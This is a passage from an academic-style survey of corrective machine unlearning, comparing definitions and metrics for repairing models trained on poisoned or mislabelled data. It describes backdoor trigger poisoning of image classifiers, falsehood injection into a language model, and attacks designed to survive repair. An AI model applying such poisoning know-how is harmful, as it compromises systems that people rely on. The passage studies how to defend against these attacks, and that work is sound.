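One objection to corrective unlearning is that if missed records cause the trouble, developers should look harder for them instead, because retraining will be the right reference again once they find them all.

Goel and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They reply that researchers have long studied detection and have methods for finding mislabelled, biased and poisoned data. They assume that developers already use such methods, and that the remaining problem is what to do with an expensive model once some of its data turns out to be bad. The expense of retraining explains why a developer would want to edit the model instead, but an objector could accept that and still say that the developer should finish searching for bad data first.

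The statistical argument is the better answer, because it explains why she may be unable to finish. Evidence on actual searches is mixed. In *Delta-Influence* (2024), researchers tried to trace a poisoned model's mistake on a test picture to the training images responsible. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. A straightforward use of the best available influence functions did not accurately identify the poisoned images in deep networks, so they designed a modified method. KARMA, however, found nearly all of the polluted examples in its tests on simpler detectors. Searching for the rest is worthwhile in some cases, and Goel and colleagues themselves list inferring more bad records from a sample as a question for future work.

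A second answer doesn't depend on detection being impossible. A developer might be able to undo what the bad records did to the model without identifying all of them. If each of 500 poisoned images trains the model to link white pixels with class zero, then 50 of them may be enough to find the weights that store the link. Changing those weights would undo the effect of the other 450 as well. Goel and colleagues think this may be feasible when the sample represents the whole. Experiments with particular methods are needed to show whether it works in practice, and even in principle it depends on some assumptions about the sample.

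### What the argument assumes

Goel and colleagues assume that the identified records are a uniform random sample of the corrupted ones. A random audit gives such a sample and also lets the developer estimate how many corrupted records she has missed. For example, finding 50 poisoned images among 5,000 inspected suggests about 500 in a dataset of 50,000.

The assumption that the known bad records represent the rest fails if they come from a tip-off about one source. Suppose one attacker planted white squares and another planted a faint stripe, and the tip-off concerns only the squares. The known records then provide no information about the stripe to guide a repair. Even a random audit gives a biased sample if the inspectors catch obvious poison but miss subtle poison. In these cases the objection to retraining still holds, because the missed records are still in the data, but repairing the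 model from a sample also becomes less promising. Goel and colleagues leave open how large a sample must be, and what other conditions it must meet, to represent the whole well enough.

They also assume that the developer does not know the type of manipulation. A developer who does know it can use defences designed for poisoning or, if she can obtain correct labels, knowledge editing, which directly changes particular answers in a trained model. *Potion* (2024) presents an unlearning method that deals only with poison triggers. Knowing the type also undermines the statistical argument, because a developer looking for a small fixed patch has far fewer rules to choose between than one looking for any kind of manipulation.

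If the type of corruption is unknown, repair is much harder because the method must work on triggers, swapped classes and anything else an attacker might invent. Schoepf and colleagues report that existing methods each succeed on some kinds of corruption and fail badly on others, and warn that this makes them risky when the developer doesn't know which kind is present. An attacker who knew the repair method could also design corruption to survive it. Goel and colleagues tested only trigger poisoning and class-swap mislabelling, and leave such adaptive attacks to later research.

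Their definition of the problem also assumes that the developer still has the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where she does not. She then has no forget set, α does not apply, and she cannot retrain without the bad records. The paper's method briefly trains the corrupted model on a substitute set of examples that strengthens the corruption, records how the weights change, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The substitute examples have to resemble the original corruption, so instead of a uniform sample of the bad data, the developer needs some knowledge of what type of corruption it was.

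The last assumption is that there are no false positives, so every record in the forget set is corrupt. Suppose the developer puts 400 images in the forget set, 300 poisoned and 100 clean. Dividing 400 by the 500 poisoned images gives an α of 0.8, but she has found only 60% of the poison, and 200 poisoned images remain. The retrain reference would also lack 100 clean images that the clean reference includes. Even if she later found all the poison, the two references would still differ by those 100 images.

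For retraining, such errors make the dataset slightly smaller, which matters little unless the discarded records were rare cases. But a search is likely to flag rare cases by mistake, since an unusual but correct scan can look like an error. Such errors do more harm when a method uses the forget set as its guide to the corruption. SCRUB, for example, would push the model away from the correct answers on the 100 clean images. Goel and colleagues warn that corrective unlearning may not always be tractable when the forget set contains such errors.

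## A third view: match a model that never saw any of the bad data

Goel and colleagues judge a repaired model by whether its answers are correct, rather than by whether it matches another model. In their 2026 paper on terminology, Triantafillou and colleagues still judge by matching, but they change which model the repaired one should match. They argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different problems. The first, which they call untraining, is undoing the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set. The second, for which they reserve the word "unlearning", is removing the whole behaviour that those examples represent, including whatever the model learned from examples outside the forget set.

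The terms "untraining" and "unlearning" mirror "training" and "learning". Training means lowering the loss on a finite set of examples, while learning means doing well on new examples of the same kind. Training usually leads to learning, but not always. For example, a model may only memorise its data. Similarly, untraining sometimes leads to unlearning.

Their example is a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars, and a forget set of two circles and one star. A model trained without those three shapes still gets the two circles right, because it learned from many other circles, but it gets the star wrong. That model is the target for untraining. The target for unlearning the behaviour "being a circle or a star" is a model that gets every circle and every star wrong.

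### The same comparison with a different reference

Let C be all the training examples that express some behaviour, such as the link between white pixels and class zero, and let F be the ones that someone has found. The two goals are then

untraining: U(A(D), F, D) is indistinguishable in distribution from A(D \ F);

unlearning: U(A(D), F, D) is indistinguishable in distribution from A(D \ C).

The algorithm U receives the same three inputs in both lines, and only the reference differs. The first line, the privacy standard, uses the retrain reference, and the second uses the clean reference. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure "indistinguishable" in the second line. One could use the ε and δ of the privacy definition or another measure of distance between distributions.

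If the developer has found 400 of 500 poisoned images, the algorithm has to match a model that never saw any of the 500, without being told which other 100 images are poisoned.

This is harder than the definition suggests, because F alone does not determine C. Suppose F is ten cat pictures labelled "dog". They could be a sample of all the cats labelled "dog", of a swap that also labelled dogs "cat", or of every wrong label in the dataset. Each reading gives a different C and so a different clean reference, and no algorithm can match all three. The definition has no definite target until someone decides which behaviour the examples represent. An experimenter who planted the errors has already made that decision, but a developer who finds ten suspicious labels has to guess.

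### Two cases where untraining changes almost nothing

Triantafillou and colleagues use two cases to show how much untraining and unlearning can differ. In the first, the forget set contains only examples that the model has not memorised, meaning that a model trained without any one of them would still give it the recorded label. The retrain reference then behaves much like the original model, so the right way to untrain is to leave the model unchanged. Unlearning the behaviour would require changing the model a great deal, because a model that never trained on any example of it would behave quite differently.

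Poisoned images probably fit this description. If one of the 500 is removed from the training set, the model still learns from the other 499 to put white-cornered pictures in class zero, so it would give the removed image the same wrong label. That image's memorisation score is therefore close to zero, and untraining it perfectly would leave the trigger intact.

The step from "no example is memorised" to "leave the model as it is" holds only when enough similar examples remain in the training set. The memorisation score measures the effect of removing one record at a time, and a group of records can matter a great deal even when each member is dispensable. All 500 poisoned images may have scores near zero, yet a model trained without any of them would have no trigger. If F contained all 500, untraining would require the same large change as unlearning. The same caution applies to what Triantafillou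 and colleagues call cross-influence, the effect that including one record has on the model's answer for another. They describe unlearning as removing the cross-influence of every example in C, but the cross-influence of any single poisoned image may be negligible when 499 others have the same effect.

The second case is a model trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy has the same form as the privacy standard, except that it compares training with and without a single record. If the forget set is one record and the unlearning algorithm returns the original model, the two conditions are the same. So if a patient who had contributed one scan withdrew, a hospital that trained its model this way could leave the model unchanged and still meet the privacy standard, with the ε and δ it trained with.

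The guarantee weakens for larger forget sets. With δ at zero, removing k records multiplies ε by k. An ε of 0.1 for one record becomes 40 for 400 records, and e^40 is an 18-digit number, so the guarantee is too weak to help judge whether doing nothing is enough.

The weakening also explains why such a model can still have learned a behaviour. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from any one record, but it learns a trigger from hundreds. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model may generalise perfectly to the behaviour without having memorised a single example of it, and unlearning would have to take it from there to knowing nothing about the behaviour. How well the model can learn the behaviour depends on ε. If ε were 0.001, removing all 500 poisoned images could change any probability by a factor of no more than about 1.65, so the model could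 not have learned the trigger reliably. But the same limit would apply to any 500 correct records, so the model would also struggle to learn a rare disease.

### Matching the clean model or getting the answers right

Goel and colleagues also compare the repaired model with one trained without any of the bad data, but only on accuracy. They count a repair as good if the repaired model's accuracy on the affected domain comes close to the clean model's. Triantafillou and colleagues want the whole distribution of repaired models to be indistinguishable from the distribution of clean ones.

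The second demand is stronger, and it implies the first when ε and δ are small. Repaired models can then misclassify any given triggered picture only slightly more often than clean models do, so their average accuracy can't be far below the clean reference's.

A repaired model can pass the accuracy test without matching a clean model. Goel and colleagues tested repairs on PCam, a collection of lymph-node images that a model classifies by whether they show cancer that has spread. With only two possible answers, moving away from a wrong one means moving towards the right one. SCRUB, which pushes a model's answers on the found records away from its original answers, therefore corrected the poisoned model well enough to pass the accuracy test, even when most of the poison was still unfound. But a clean model has never seen the found records and treats them like any other new images, while SCRUB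 pushes hard on exactly those records. Kurmanji and colleagues had found that this kind of push helps an attacker pick out the removed records. Nobody ran the same attack on the PCam models, but a distributional test would probably distinguish the repaired models from clean ones.

A model can also differ internally from the clean reference while its answers look right. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studies models whose outputs suggest they have forgotten some data, although information about that data can still be recovered from the last internal layer before the answer. It compares them with a model retrained without the forget set, which is the clean reference when the forget set is complete.

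Matching the clean reference also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Suppose every scan of a rare condition in the training set is labeled "healthy", and the developer finds them all. A model trained without those scans has no examples of the condition and will probably miss it. An edited model that misses it in the same way has unlearned the bad data perfectly. It also gets full marks on Goel and colleagues' measure, which only requires it to be as accurate as the clean reference. To detect the condition, the developer would have to correct the labels instead of removing the scans.

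Triantafillou and colleagues draw a similar distinction between unlearning and model editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. Like unlearning, editing has to reach beyond the examples given. If an editor makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the change should carry over to rephrased questions. But researchers judge an edit by the model's outputs, whereas unlearning requires a statistical relationship between the model's weights and those of a reference model. By that criterion, corrective unlearning is closer to editing, because it is judged by accuracy scores. Triantafillou and colleagues still class it as a type of unlearning, because the developer starts from a partial list of the bad data.

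### Where the dividing line falls

Goel and colleagues divide the field by purpose, treating privacy deletion and the repair of bad data as separate problems, however much of the bad data the developer has found. Triantafillou and colleagues divide it by whether the removal has to extend beyond the examples given. They class the removal of mislabelled, outdated or noisy records as untraining, alongside privacy deletion, and cite Kurmanji and colleagues, whose forget sets contained all the mislabelled pictures.

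So a fully identified set of wrong labels counts as a corrective case under one distinction and a privacy case under the other. The reference model is the same either way, since F and C are the same set, but the scoring differs because only untraining penalises a model for giving better answers than the retrained one.

Drawing the line by reach also catches cases that drawing it by purpose misses. Suppose someone asks a company to remove her face from a model but can supply only one of the many photographs of her in its training data. Her purpose is privacy, but matching a model retrained without that one photograph would leave her face in the model, so her request is better classed as unlearning. For the fully identified wrong labels, purpose matters more, because the developer has no reason to hide that a mislabelled picture was once in the training set. A developer therefore needs to know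 both the reach and the purpose of a request.

One of two objections that Triantafillou and colleagues answer is that the field already separates "data unlearning" from "class" or "concept unlearning". They reply that it is unclear whether these terms describe the procedure or its result. A developer always gives the algorithm some data, and the result can be no change, the loss of a few memorised answers, or the loss of an entire concept. Their own terms specify the result by naming the reference model.

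The other objection is that no shared vocabulary is needed if each paper states clearly which problem it studies. Supporters of shared definitions concede that coordinating them across a large and fast-growing literature would take a lot of work, but argue that it would help researchers choose suitable baselines and share findings. Their best argument is that tests get misused. A membership inference test on the found records suits untraining, but a model can pass it and still have the unwanted behaviour. A reviewer who doesn't separate the problems may demand that test from a paper on unlearning. A clear problem statement in each paper would prevent much of this, so the case for new names is weaker than the case for stating the reference model.

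Triantafillou and colleagues, who support this definition, acknowledge that it is hard to apply because in practice nobody can specify every instance of a behaviour in the forget set. They therefore want algorithms that generalise from some examples, but without the full set a developer cannot train the clean reference to check the result. They also exclude some abilities from the definition. A model learns to detect edges from many kinds of picture, for example, so there may be no natural subset of the data to leave out. With large language models, researchers often don't know which training examples produced a behaviour, and the forget set may not have been in the training data at all. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the definition could be broadened to allow for this.

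The later paper *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) also draws this distinction. It limits its method to removing a class, a group or a behaviour "of which the forget set is a sample", and treats deleting arbitrary individual records as a separate problem with its own reference. Its formal target is still the model retrained without the forget set, which is the clean reference only if the forget set contains all the training data for that concept.

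### Moving the data away from an unwanted distribution

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, also want to remove more than a list of records, but they define success by the data and not by a reference model. They treat the unwanted material, such as toxic comments, as samples from a probability distribution p₁ and the material worth keeping as samples from another, p₂. The aim is an edited dataset with a distribution p that satisfies

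KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ r and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ s.

KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over examples drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each example is under q than under p. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first inequality therefore keeps the edited data at least r away from the unwanted distribution, and the second keeps it within s of the wanted one.

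For bell curves of the same shape, Allouah and colleagues work out the best available trade. If K is the divergence KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), then reaching a removal level r of at least K costs

s = (√r − √K)².

Keeping only the wanted data gives r = K with no loss. When K is 2, accepting a loss of 0.1 raises r to about 3. Allouah and colleagues conclude that keeping only the wanted data, though a common default, is not the best choice, since a small loss allows a good deal more removal. But a model trained on only the wanted data is the clean reference, which Triantafillou and colleagues treat as the target. On Allouah and colleagues' view, that target is one point on a curve, and a developer who wants to get further from toxic language may reasonably go past it.

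Allouah and colleagues assume that an earlier step, such as keyword filtering or human annotation, has already identified the unwanted samples, so their framework doesn't address the problem of a developer with only a partial list. They ask how few of the identified samples need to be deleted. Their method deletes the samples furthest from the wanted data first. On toxic comments, spam messages and CIFAR-10 pictures, it needed 15% to 50% fewer deletions than full removal to achieve effects such as halving the model's accuracy on the forget set. Halving accuracy is a weaker standard than matching a clean model, and it would be a poor one for removing a trigger.

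Their theory also gives little guidance on leftover poison. In the bell-curve setting with random deletions, leftover unwanted samples matter only through the square of their ratio to the wanted ones, which is about four in a million for 100 leftovers and 49,500 good images. This is reassuring if the model fits only an average, which 100 samples can barely shift. The result doesn't carry over to poisoning, because a network can learn "white corner means class zero" as a separate rule from a few consistent examples.

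In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) keep the aim but replace the divergences with a hypothesis test that compares the edited data with the wanted and unwanted distributions. They also prove rules for combining several unwanted distributions, which is closer to a dataset with more than one source of bad records. Like Allouah and colleagues, they study which samples to remove and don't address samples that nobody has found.

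### Deletion defined by a dataset, control defined by a policy

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also think that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", particularly in work on large language models. But they would reserve it for dataset-defined deletion, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. This kind of deletion removes the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and it succeeds if the model is close to one retrained without that set. Yoon and colleagues use other names, such as suppression, editing and alignment, for work whose goal comes from a policy about what a model should do.

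They argue that a policy always requires choices that the training data cannot settle. A company that wants its model to "forget" how to make bombs has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or general chemistry as well. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A deletion request avoids such questions because the forget set and the retrained model determine the answer. The ambiguity about the ten cat pictures is similar, which suggests that unlearning in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense always includes a small policy decision.

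Yoon and colleagues think deletion should cover what they call derived capabilities, abilities that a model gains from the forget set and applies elsewhere, as well as individual answers. If a developer trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, the model should lose any general mathematical skill it would not have had otherwise, as well as refuse to repeat those solutions. They treat a poisoned model's trigger as another derived capability.

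By the same reasoning, a successful repair can count as failed unlearning when the list of bad data is incomplete. Yoon and colleagues hold that deletion should not suppress a capability the retrained model has. If the 100 missed images are enough to teach the retrained model the trigger, then a repaired model without the trigger fails as unlearning, and the developer's success should be called something else.

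| Request | Goel and colleagues | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient withdraws a heart scan | Privacy deletion | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| A developer has found all 500 poisoned images | Corrective unlearning | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| A developer has found 400 of the 500 | Corrective unlearning | Unlearning | Suppression or editing |
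| A company wants a model to stop helping with bombs | Outside their setting | Unlearning, if the relevant training data can be defined | Alignment or suppression |

Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a very large model is often impossible, but argue that this doesn't justify redefining the goal. They say researchers should compare against the best available stand-in and state what it approximates. One stand-in they suggest is the strongest copy of the model saved before the forget set entered training. This suggestion is more useful for corrupted data than for privacy, because a developer may know when a compromised source joined the training data without knowing which of its records are bad. If all the corruption came from that source, a copy saved before that date was trained on none of it, including bad records the developer would never have found. However, that copy also lacks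 every good record added since.

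## How a repair is scored: clean accuracy, attack success rate and recovery

Whether a repair aims to match a clean model or to get the right answers, researchers who study corrupted data mostly score it the same way. They run the repaired model on pictures that the corruption affects and on pictures that it doesn't, then count how many answers match the true labels or the label the attacker wanted. The choice of pictures and labels can reverse the ranking of two repairs.

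### What can happen to a triggered picture

Suppose a model has learned the white-pixel trigger from 500 poisoned images, and someone shows it a new picture of a dog with the white pixels added. The model can answer "dog", it can answer with class zero, as the attacker wanted, or it can give another wrong answer, such as "frog".

Let M be the model under test, x a picture, y its true label, z the attacker's class, and t(x) the picture with the trigger added. Then

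clean accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y | x is outside the affected domain],

attack success rate = Pr[M(t(x)) = z | y ≠ z],

corrected accuracy = Pr[M(x) = y | x is in the affected domain].

The vertical bar means "given that", and experimenters estimate each probability as a share of test pictures. Clean accuracy shows whether the repair damaged the rest of the model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered dogs that the model puts in class zero, and corrected accuracy is the share it classifies as dogs. Goel and colleagues score repairs by clean accuracy and corrected accuracy, which also work when cat and dog labels are swapped and there is no trigger or attacker's class.

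With two classes, corrected accuracy is one minus the attack success rate. With ten, that figure is only an upper limit, because a picture the model no longer assigns to the attacker's target class may still get another wrong label.

The condition y ≠ z in the attack success rate is easy to overlook. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods in six situations, one of which was the removal of poison. For that situation, Li and colleagues put a 4-by-4 patch in the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, labelled them all class zero, and gave every method the full list of poisoned pictures. Their model retrained without any of the poison still had an attack success rate of about 10%, because the count included the tenth of test pictures that really belonged to class zero. Under the definition above, the same model would score close to zero, so figures from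 different papers are not always comparable.

Li and colleagues scored this experiment by clean accuracy and attack success rate, which together catch some failures that either would miss alone. One method made the model put nearly everything in class zero, which gave 10% clean accuracy and an attack success rate near 100%. A model that called everything a frog would have an attack success rate of zero, but its clean accuracy would also be 10%. The two measures can't catch a model that behaves well on ordinary pictures and answers "frog" whenever it sees the patch. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the methods neutralised the backdoor while keeping accuracy high, which is true in the sense that the patch no longer led to class zero. Checking whether the models then recognised the dogs would take a third measurement, accuracy on patched pictures with their true labels.

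### A low attack success rate without a repair

The figures in the next table are invented to show how much the scores can differ. They all describe the same set of new triggered pictures, none of which really belongs to class zero, so the first three columns add up to 100% in each row.

| Model | Attack success rate | Other wrong answers | Corrected accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the trigger | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
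| Retrained without the found images | 93% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Repaired model A | 5% | 75% | 20% | 19% |
| Repaired model B | 8% | 8% | 84% | 94% |
| Clean reference | 1% | 10% | 89% | 100% |

Model A has the lowest attack success rate of the three attempts, slightly below B's, but it still misclassifies four in five triggered pictures. It no longer tends to label them class zero, but it hasn't recovered the ability to classify them correctly. If a car's model misreads a triggered stop sign, it matters little for the passengers' safety which wrong sign it predicts.

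The last column puts corrected accuracy on a scale where the original model is at zero and the clean reference at 100%:

recovery = (repaired − original) / (clean reference − original).

For model A this is (20 − 4) / (89 − 4), or 16/85, about 19%. For model B it is 80/85, or 94%. Mozafari and colleagues report a recovery rate of this kind, which measures how much of the gap between the corrupted model and a clean one the repair has closed.

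Goel and colleagues build their main criterion on corrected accuracy too, but they turn it round. Instead of fixing the forget set and asking how good the repair is, they ask how much of the corrupted data a method needs before its repair is good enough. Their score for a method U is the smallest identified fraction α at which

corrected accuracy of U's model ≥ 0.9 × corrected accuracy of A(D \ C).

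Goel and colleagues suggest 0.9 but say that any constant fraction would do. In the invented example, the bar is 0.9 × 89%, or 80.1%, so B clears it and A does not. If a method produced a model like B with 20% of the poison identified but fell short with 10%, its score would be 0.2, and a lower score is better. Goel and colleagues trained each setting three times and tested α in steps of 0.1, so the criterion can't separate methods that differ by less than 0.1.

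The criterion does not cover clean accuracy. The separate target for that is the clean accuracy of the clean reference. Clean accuracy hardly varied with α and is reported as an average over all ten values of α.

A fixed fraction of the clean reference's accuracy is a harder test for some kinds of corruption than for others. Suppose swapping the labels of cats and dogs leaves the original model with 50% corrected accuracy, where a clean model would have 80%. The bar is then 72%, so a repair has to close 73% of the gap, compared with almost 90% in the trigger example. If the swap had left the original model at 73%, that model would pass without any repair.

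The same problem affects the figures in *Potion*, which reports "poison healed" as a percentage of what a model retrained without any of the poison achieves. The unrepaired models score 18.24% on average. Part of that score probably comes from pictures that really belong to class zero, the class the trigger is meant to produce. In one test, a method given a single poisoned image scored exactly 18.24% without lowering clean accuracy, which suggests that it changed nothing important. If the scale started at 18.24%, that method would score zero, and the average for retraining without the found images would fall from 40.68% to roughly 27%. The conversion is rough because both figures are averages over many experiments.

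### Forgetting a falsehood and recovering the fact

The difference between models A and B also appears in language models corrupted by false statements. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forgetting, the usual aim, from restorative unlearning, the more demanding aim of returning the model to the knowledge it had before it was trained on the bad documents.

Rezaei and colleagues collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth. Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, answered about 66% of questions about these facts correctly. The researchers then replaced many of the facts with plausible falsehoods, had another language model write 3,000 passages containing them, and trained Llama further on those passages. One of the six versions of the passages contained only the falsehoods, and the others mixed in increasing amounts of correct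 but unrelated material. To the researchers' surprise, this material made the corruption more effective. In the most effective version, accuracy fell to about 44%. They gave the unlearning methods the false passages but no correct facts about the 50 people. The clean reference here is the model before it was trained on the false passages.

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the false passages. With the second most corrupting version of the passages, it lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 35.3%, a recovery of about −52%. A second method moves the model's predictions on the passages as far as possible from those of the corrupted model, and its recovery was about −19%. A third, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each false passage as an example of a bad answer and makes it less likely than it was under the corrupted model. NPO raised accuracy to 63.4%, a recovery of 88%. Rezaei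 and colleagues publish the accuracies but not the recovery figures, which are calculated from them.

They also sorted the questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong by what happened to each after unlearning:

| Method | Correct fact recovered | Falsehood replaced by another wrong answer | Falsehood unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| Moving predictions away | 39% | 50% | 11% |
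| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% |

Gradient ascent behaved like model A. It removed the falsehood in almost nine cases out of ten, and would have scored close to NPO on a test that only checked whether the model still repeated the false claims. But two thirds of the time, its new answer was also wrong. Rezaei and colleagues saw the same pattern in the models' answer probabilities. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the falsehood but raised the probability of random plausible answers, whereas NPO shifted probability back to the original answers.

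The table also shows how much a single recovery figure can leave out. Moving the predictions away recovered 39% of the lost facts, but overall accuracy fell because it also spoiled 26% of the facts that the corrupted model still knew. NPO's overall figure of 88% slightly overstates its recovery. It recovered 73% of the lost facts, and the overall figure is only possible if it also correctly answered some questions that the clean model got wrong.

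Recovery is also hard to interpret without knowing how much accuracy the corruption removed, because when the loss is small, a small shortfall lowers recovery sharply. NPO's final accuracy was between 62.8% and 64.9% with all six versions of the passages. Its recovery was between 82% and 94% for five of them but only 38% for the sixth. The sixth version contained only falsehoods and had lowered the model's accuracy by just 4.4 points, so a shortfall of under three points was most of the loss.

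None of the methods was given the correct facts, so NPO must have drawn on what the model still retained. Consistent with this, Rezaei and colleagues found that recovery was more likely for kinds of fact the original model answered reliably, such as citizenship, than for those it answered less reliably, such as cause of death. Recovery failed in a further experiment, in which they replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, for example changing every "John" to Mandela's name. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67% to 31%, and the best of the three methods raised it only to 32%.

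The contents of the forget set also affect the score. When Rezaei and colleagues gave the methods passages containing only the falsehoods, without the unrelated correct material, the score of the method that moves predictions away rose from 42.0% to 57.7%, and that of gradient ascent rose from 35.3% to 47.5%. NPO's score fell by about three points. The low scores are therefore partly due to correct statements in the forget set, which are like the clean images that a careless search for poison would include.

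### Unseen pictures or the corrupted ones

Goel and colleagues measure corrected accuracy on test pictures the model has never seen. Schoepf and colleagues measure it on the corrupted training pictures. Their measure, "healed", is the share of the corrupted data C, whether or not it was found, that the repaired model labels correctly. They can compute it because they corrupted the data themselves and kept the original labels.

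For trigger poisoning, unseen pictures are the better choice because the harm comes from how the model will treat new pictures that carry the trigger. A method given 90% of the poisoned images could teach the model the right answer for each one without breaking the link between white pixels and class zero. This could correct the model's answers on up to 90% of those training pictures, yet an attacker could still use the trigger on any new picture.

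Random mislabelling is the opposite case, because it mostly harms the model's predictions on the mislabelled pictures themselves. On unseen pictures the corrupted model behaves almost like a clean one, so a test set would show almost no harm. In the recovery formula, the original and the clean reference would be nearly equal, and the denominator would be close to zero. The errors show up only when the model is tested again on the mislabelled pictures, as it is for the healed score.

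Those errors matter outside the experiment only if the model is given the same inputs again. That probably won't happen with a photo classifier, but it might with a hospital's model. If a doctor asked it to review the scan of a patient whose wrong diagnosis was in the training data, it would repeat the mistake.

In their label-flipping experiments, Li and colleagues swapped some labels between the two classes in each of five pairs. They measured test accuracy and how often the model still gave the flipped training records their wrong labels. The five pairs cover all ten classes in CIFAR-10, so every ordinary test picture is in the affected domain, and plain test accuracy is in effect corrected accuracy. With 2,500 flipped labels, four methods restored test accuracy but still gave most of the flipped records their wrong labels. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to unlearn the poison,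 but the same models might well pass under the criterion of Goel and colleagues, which is based on correct answers on unseen pictures.

A perfect healed score matches that of the clean reference, which should classify the corrupted pictures about as well as any other unseen pictures. For the small CIFAR-10 networks in these experiments, that means around 90% rather than 100%, and less for cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart.

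### One number for thirty tasks

A repair can heal the corrupted pictures but ruin the model's accuracy on others, or preserve that accuracy by doing nothing. To capture both effects in one number, Schoepf and colleagues multiply the share of corrupted pictures healed by what they call utility, the accuracy on a clean test set. A model with 90% utility that heals 4% of the corrupted pictures scores 3.6%, whereas the average of the two would be 47%. Neither factor can be expected to go much above 90%, so the product's practical maximum is a little over 80%.

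The product of the two factors doesn't show which one is low. A model that heals 60% with 90% utility scores 54%, the same as one that heals 90% with 60% utility. A developer running a service with millions of ordinary users would find the second much worse, but a developer defending a camera system against a known attacker might not.

Schoepf and colleagues then average this product over thirty tasks, which combine three kinds of corruption (random mislabelling, a class swap and a trigger) with ten values of α from 0.1 to 1. For their ResNet-9 image network, gradient ascent averages 55.5%, higher than the 48.5% for the model retrained without the found records. They call this surprising because researchers had thought gradient ascent too weak to include in earlier comparisons. They also warn that the average hides whole regions of the thirty tasks where gradient ascent fails.

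The averages show some of this unevenness. The method from *Potion*, built for triggers, healed 49.4% of the corrupted pictures on average and had an average utility of 53.1%. Those two averages multiply to 26.2%, but the average of the products is 36.2%. Such a gap can occur only if healing and utility tend to be high in the same tasks, so the method must have done well on some tasks and badly damaged the model on others. For REM, the method that Schoepf and colleagues propose, the averages multiply to 73.5% and the reported average of the products is 73.4%, as one would expect from a method whose results vary less.

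The average also gives every value of α the same weight. This is optimistic about what developers will face, because few of them will inspect enough of a large dataset to find 80% of the bad records. A method that works only when α is at least 0.8 would still get credit at three of the ten values. For someone who has found 10% of the bad records, the results at α = 0.1 are more useful than the average. If they suspect a particular kind of corruption, the relevant results are those for that kind at α = 0.1.

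### Choosing the strength of a repair without the answers

Almost every method that edits a trained model has settings that control how much it changes the model. If the change is too weak, the trigger still works, and if it is too strong, the model becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs. An experimenter could try many settings and keep the one with the best corrected accuracy, but a developer can't, because she doesn't know which inputs are affected and may have no true labels for the records she has found. She also can't compute recovery, because that requires the clean reference.

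She could choose the setting with the highest accuracy on ordinary validation data, pictures set aside for such decisions. But the affected domain is usually a small part of all inputs, so a setting that leaves the trigger in place may win. Goel and colleagues therefore use a proxy, the equal-weight average of two quantities:

½ × (accuracy on validation data) + ½ × (share of the forget set whose predicted class changes).

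Attack success rate can be measured without true labels. If the model used to put a poisoned image of a dog in class zero and now puts it in any other class, the repair counts as a success on that image, even if the new class is wrong.

Like the attack success rate, the proxy doesn't measure whether a changed answer is correct. Suppose the invented models A and B both have 90% validation accuracy, and the repair affects the found images as it does unseen ones. Model A changes its answer on about 95% of the found images and B on about 92%. The proxy gives A 92.5% and B 91%, so the developer would choose A, which gets 80% of triggered pictures wrong. This problem disappears when there are only two classes. The proxy can also score a badly chosen repair setting above no repair. A model that calls everything a frog would get 10% on validation and change every answer in the forget set, for a total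 of 55%, while the original model gets 45%.

*Potion* also objects that some poisoned images really belong to class zero, about a tenth of them in CIFAR-10 if the attacker picks at random. A good repair should leave the model's answers on those images alone, so a repair can get full marks on the forget set only by damaging the model. *Potion* suggests that this explains some of the large accuracy losses in Goel and colleagues' results.

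The other objection is that the data for checking accuracy may itself contain undiscovered poison. As the repair works, the model stops giving those images their recorded labels. This looks like a loss of accuracy, so the developer may choose too weak a repair. The size of the effect depends on how much poison is left. If 100 poisoned images were missed among 49,600, they can lower measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If 900 were missed among 49,900, they can lower it by up to 1.8 points, which could be enough to change which repair the developer chooses.

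*Potion* replaces the average with a stopping rule. The developer starts with a very mild repair, strengthens it in steps, and after each step measures how often the model still gives the found images their recorded, poisoned labels. She stops once this rate falls below a fifth of its starting value. In a ten-class problem, about a tenth of the found images might rightly keep their recorded labels, and the rest of the margin guards against making the repair too strong. The rule relies on the observation that, as the repair gets stronger, the trigger stops working rather suddenly and serious damage to the model comes only afterwards.

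Both ways of tuning have been tried on Selective Synaptic Dampening, an editing method that shrinks the weights that matter much more to the found records than to the rest. Goel and colleagues searched 50 combinations of its settings for each experiment and kept the one with the best proxy score. With this search, the method healed 83.4% of the poison on *Potion*'s scale and lost 5.7 points of clean accuracy. With the stopping rule, it healed 87.5% and lost 3.8 points. Results varied widely between experiments, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the stopping rule was at least no worse and needs less computation.

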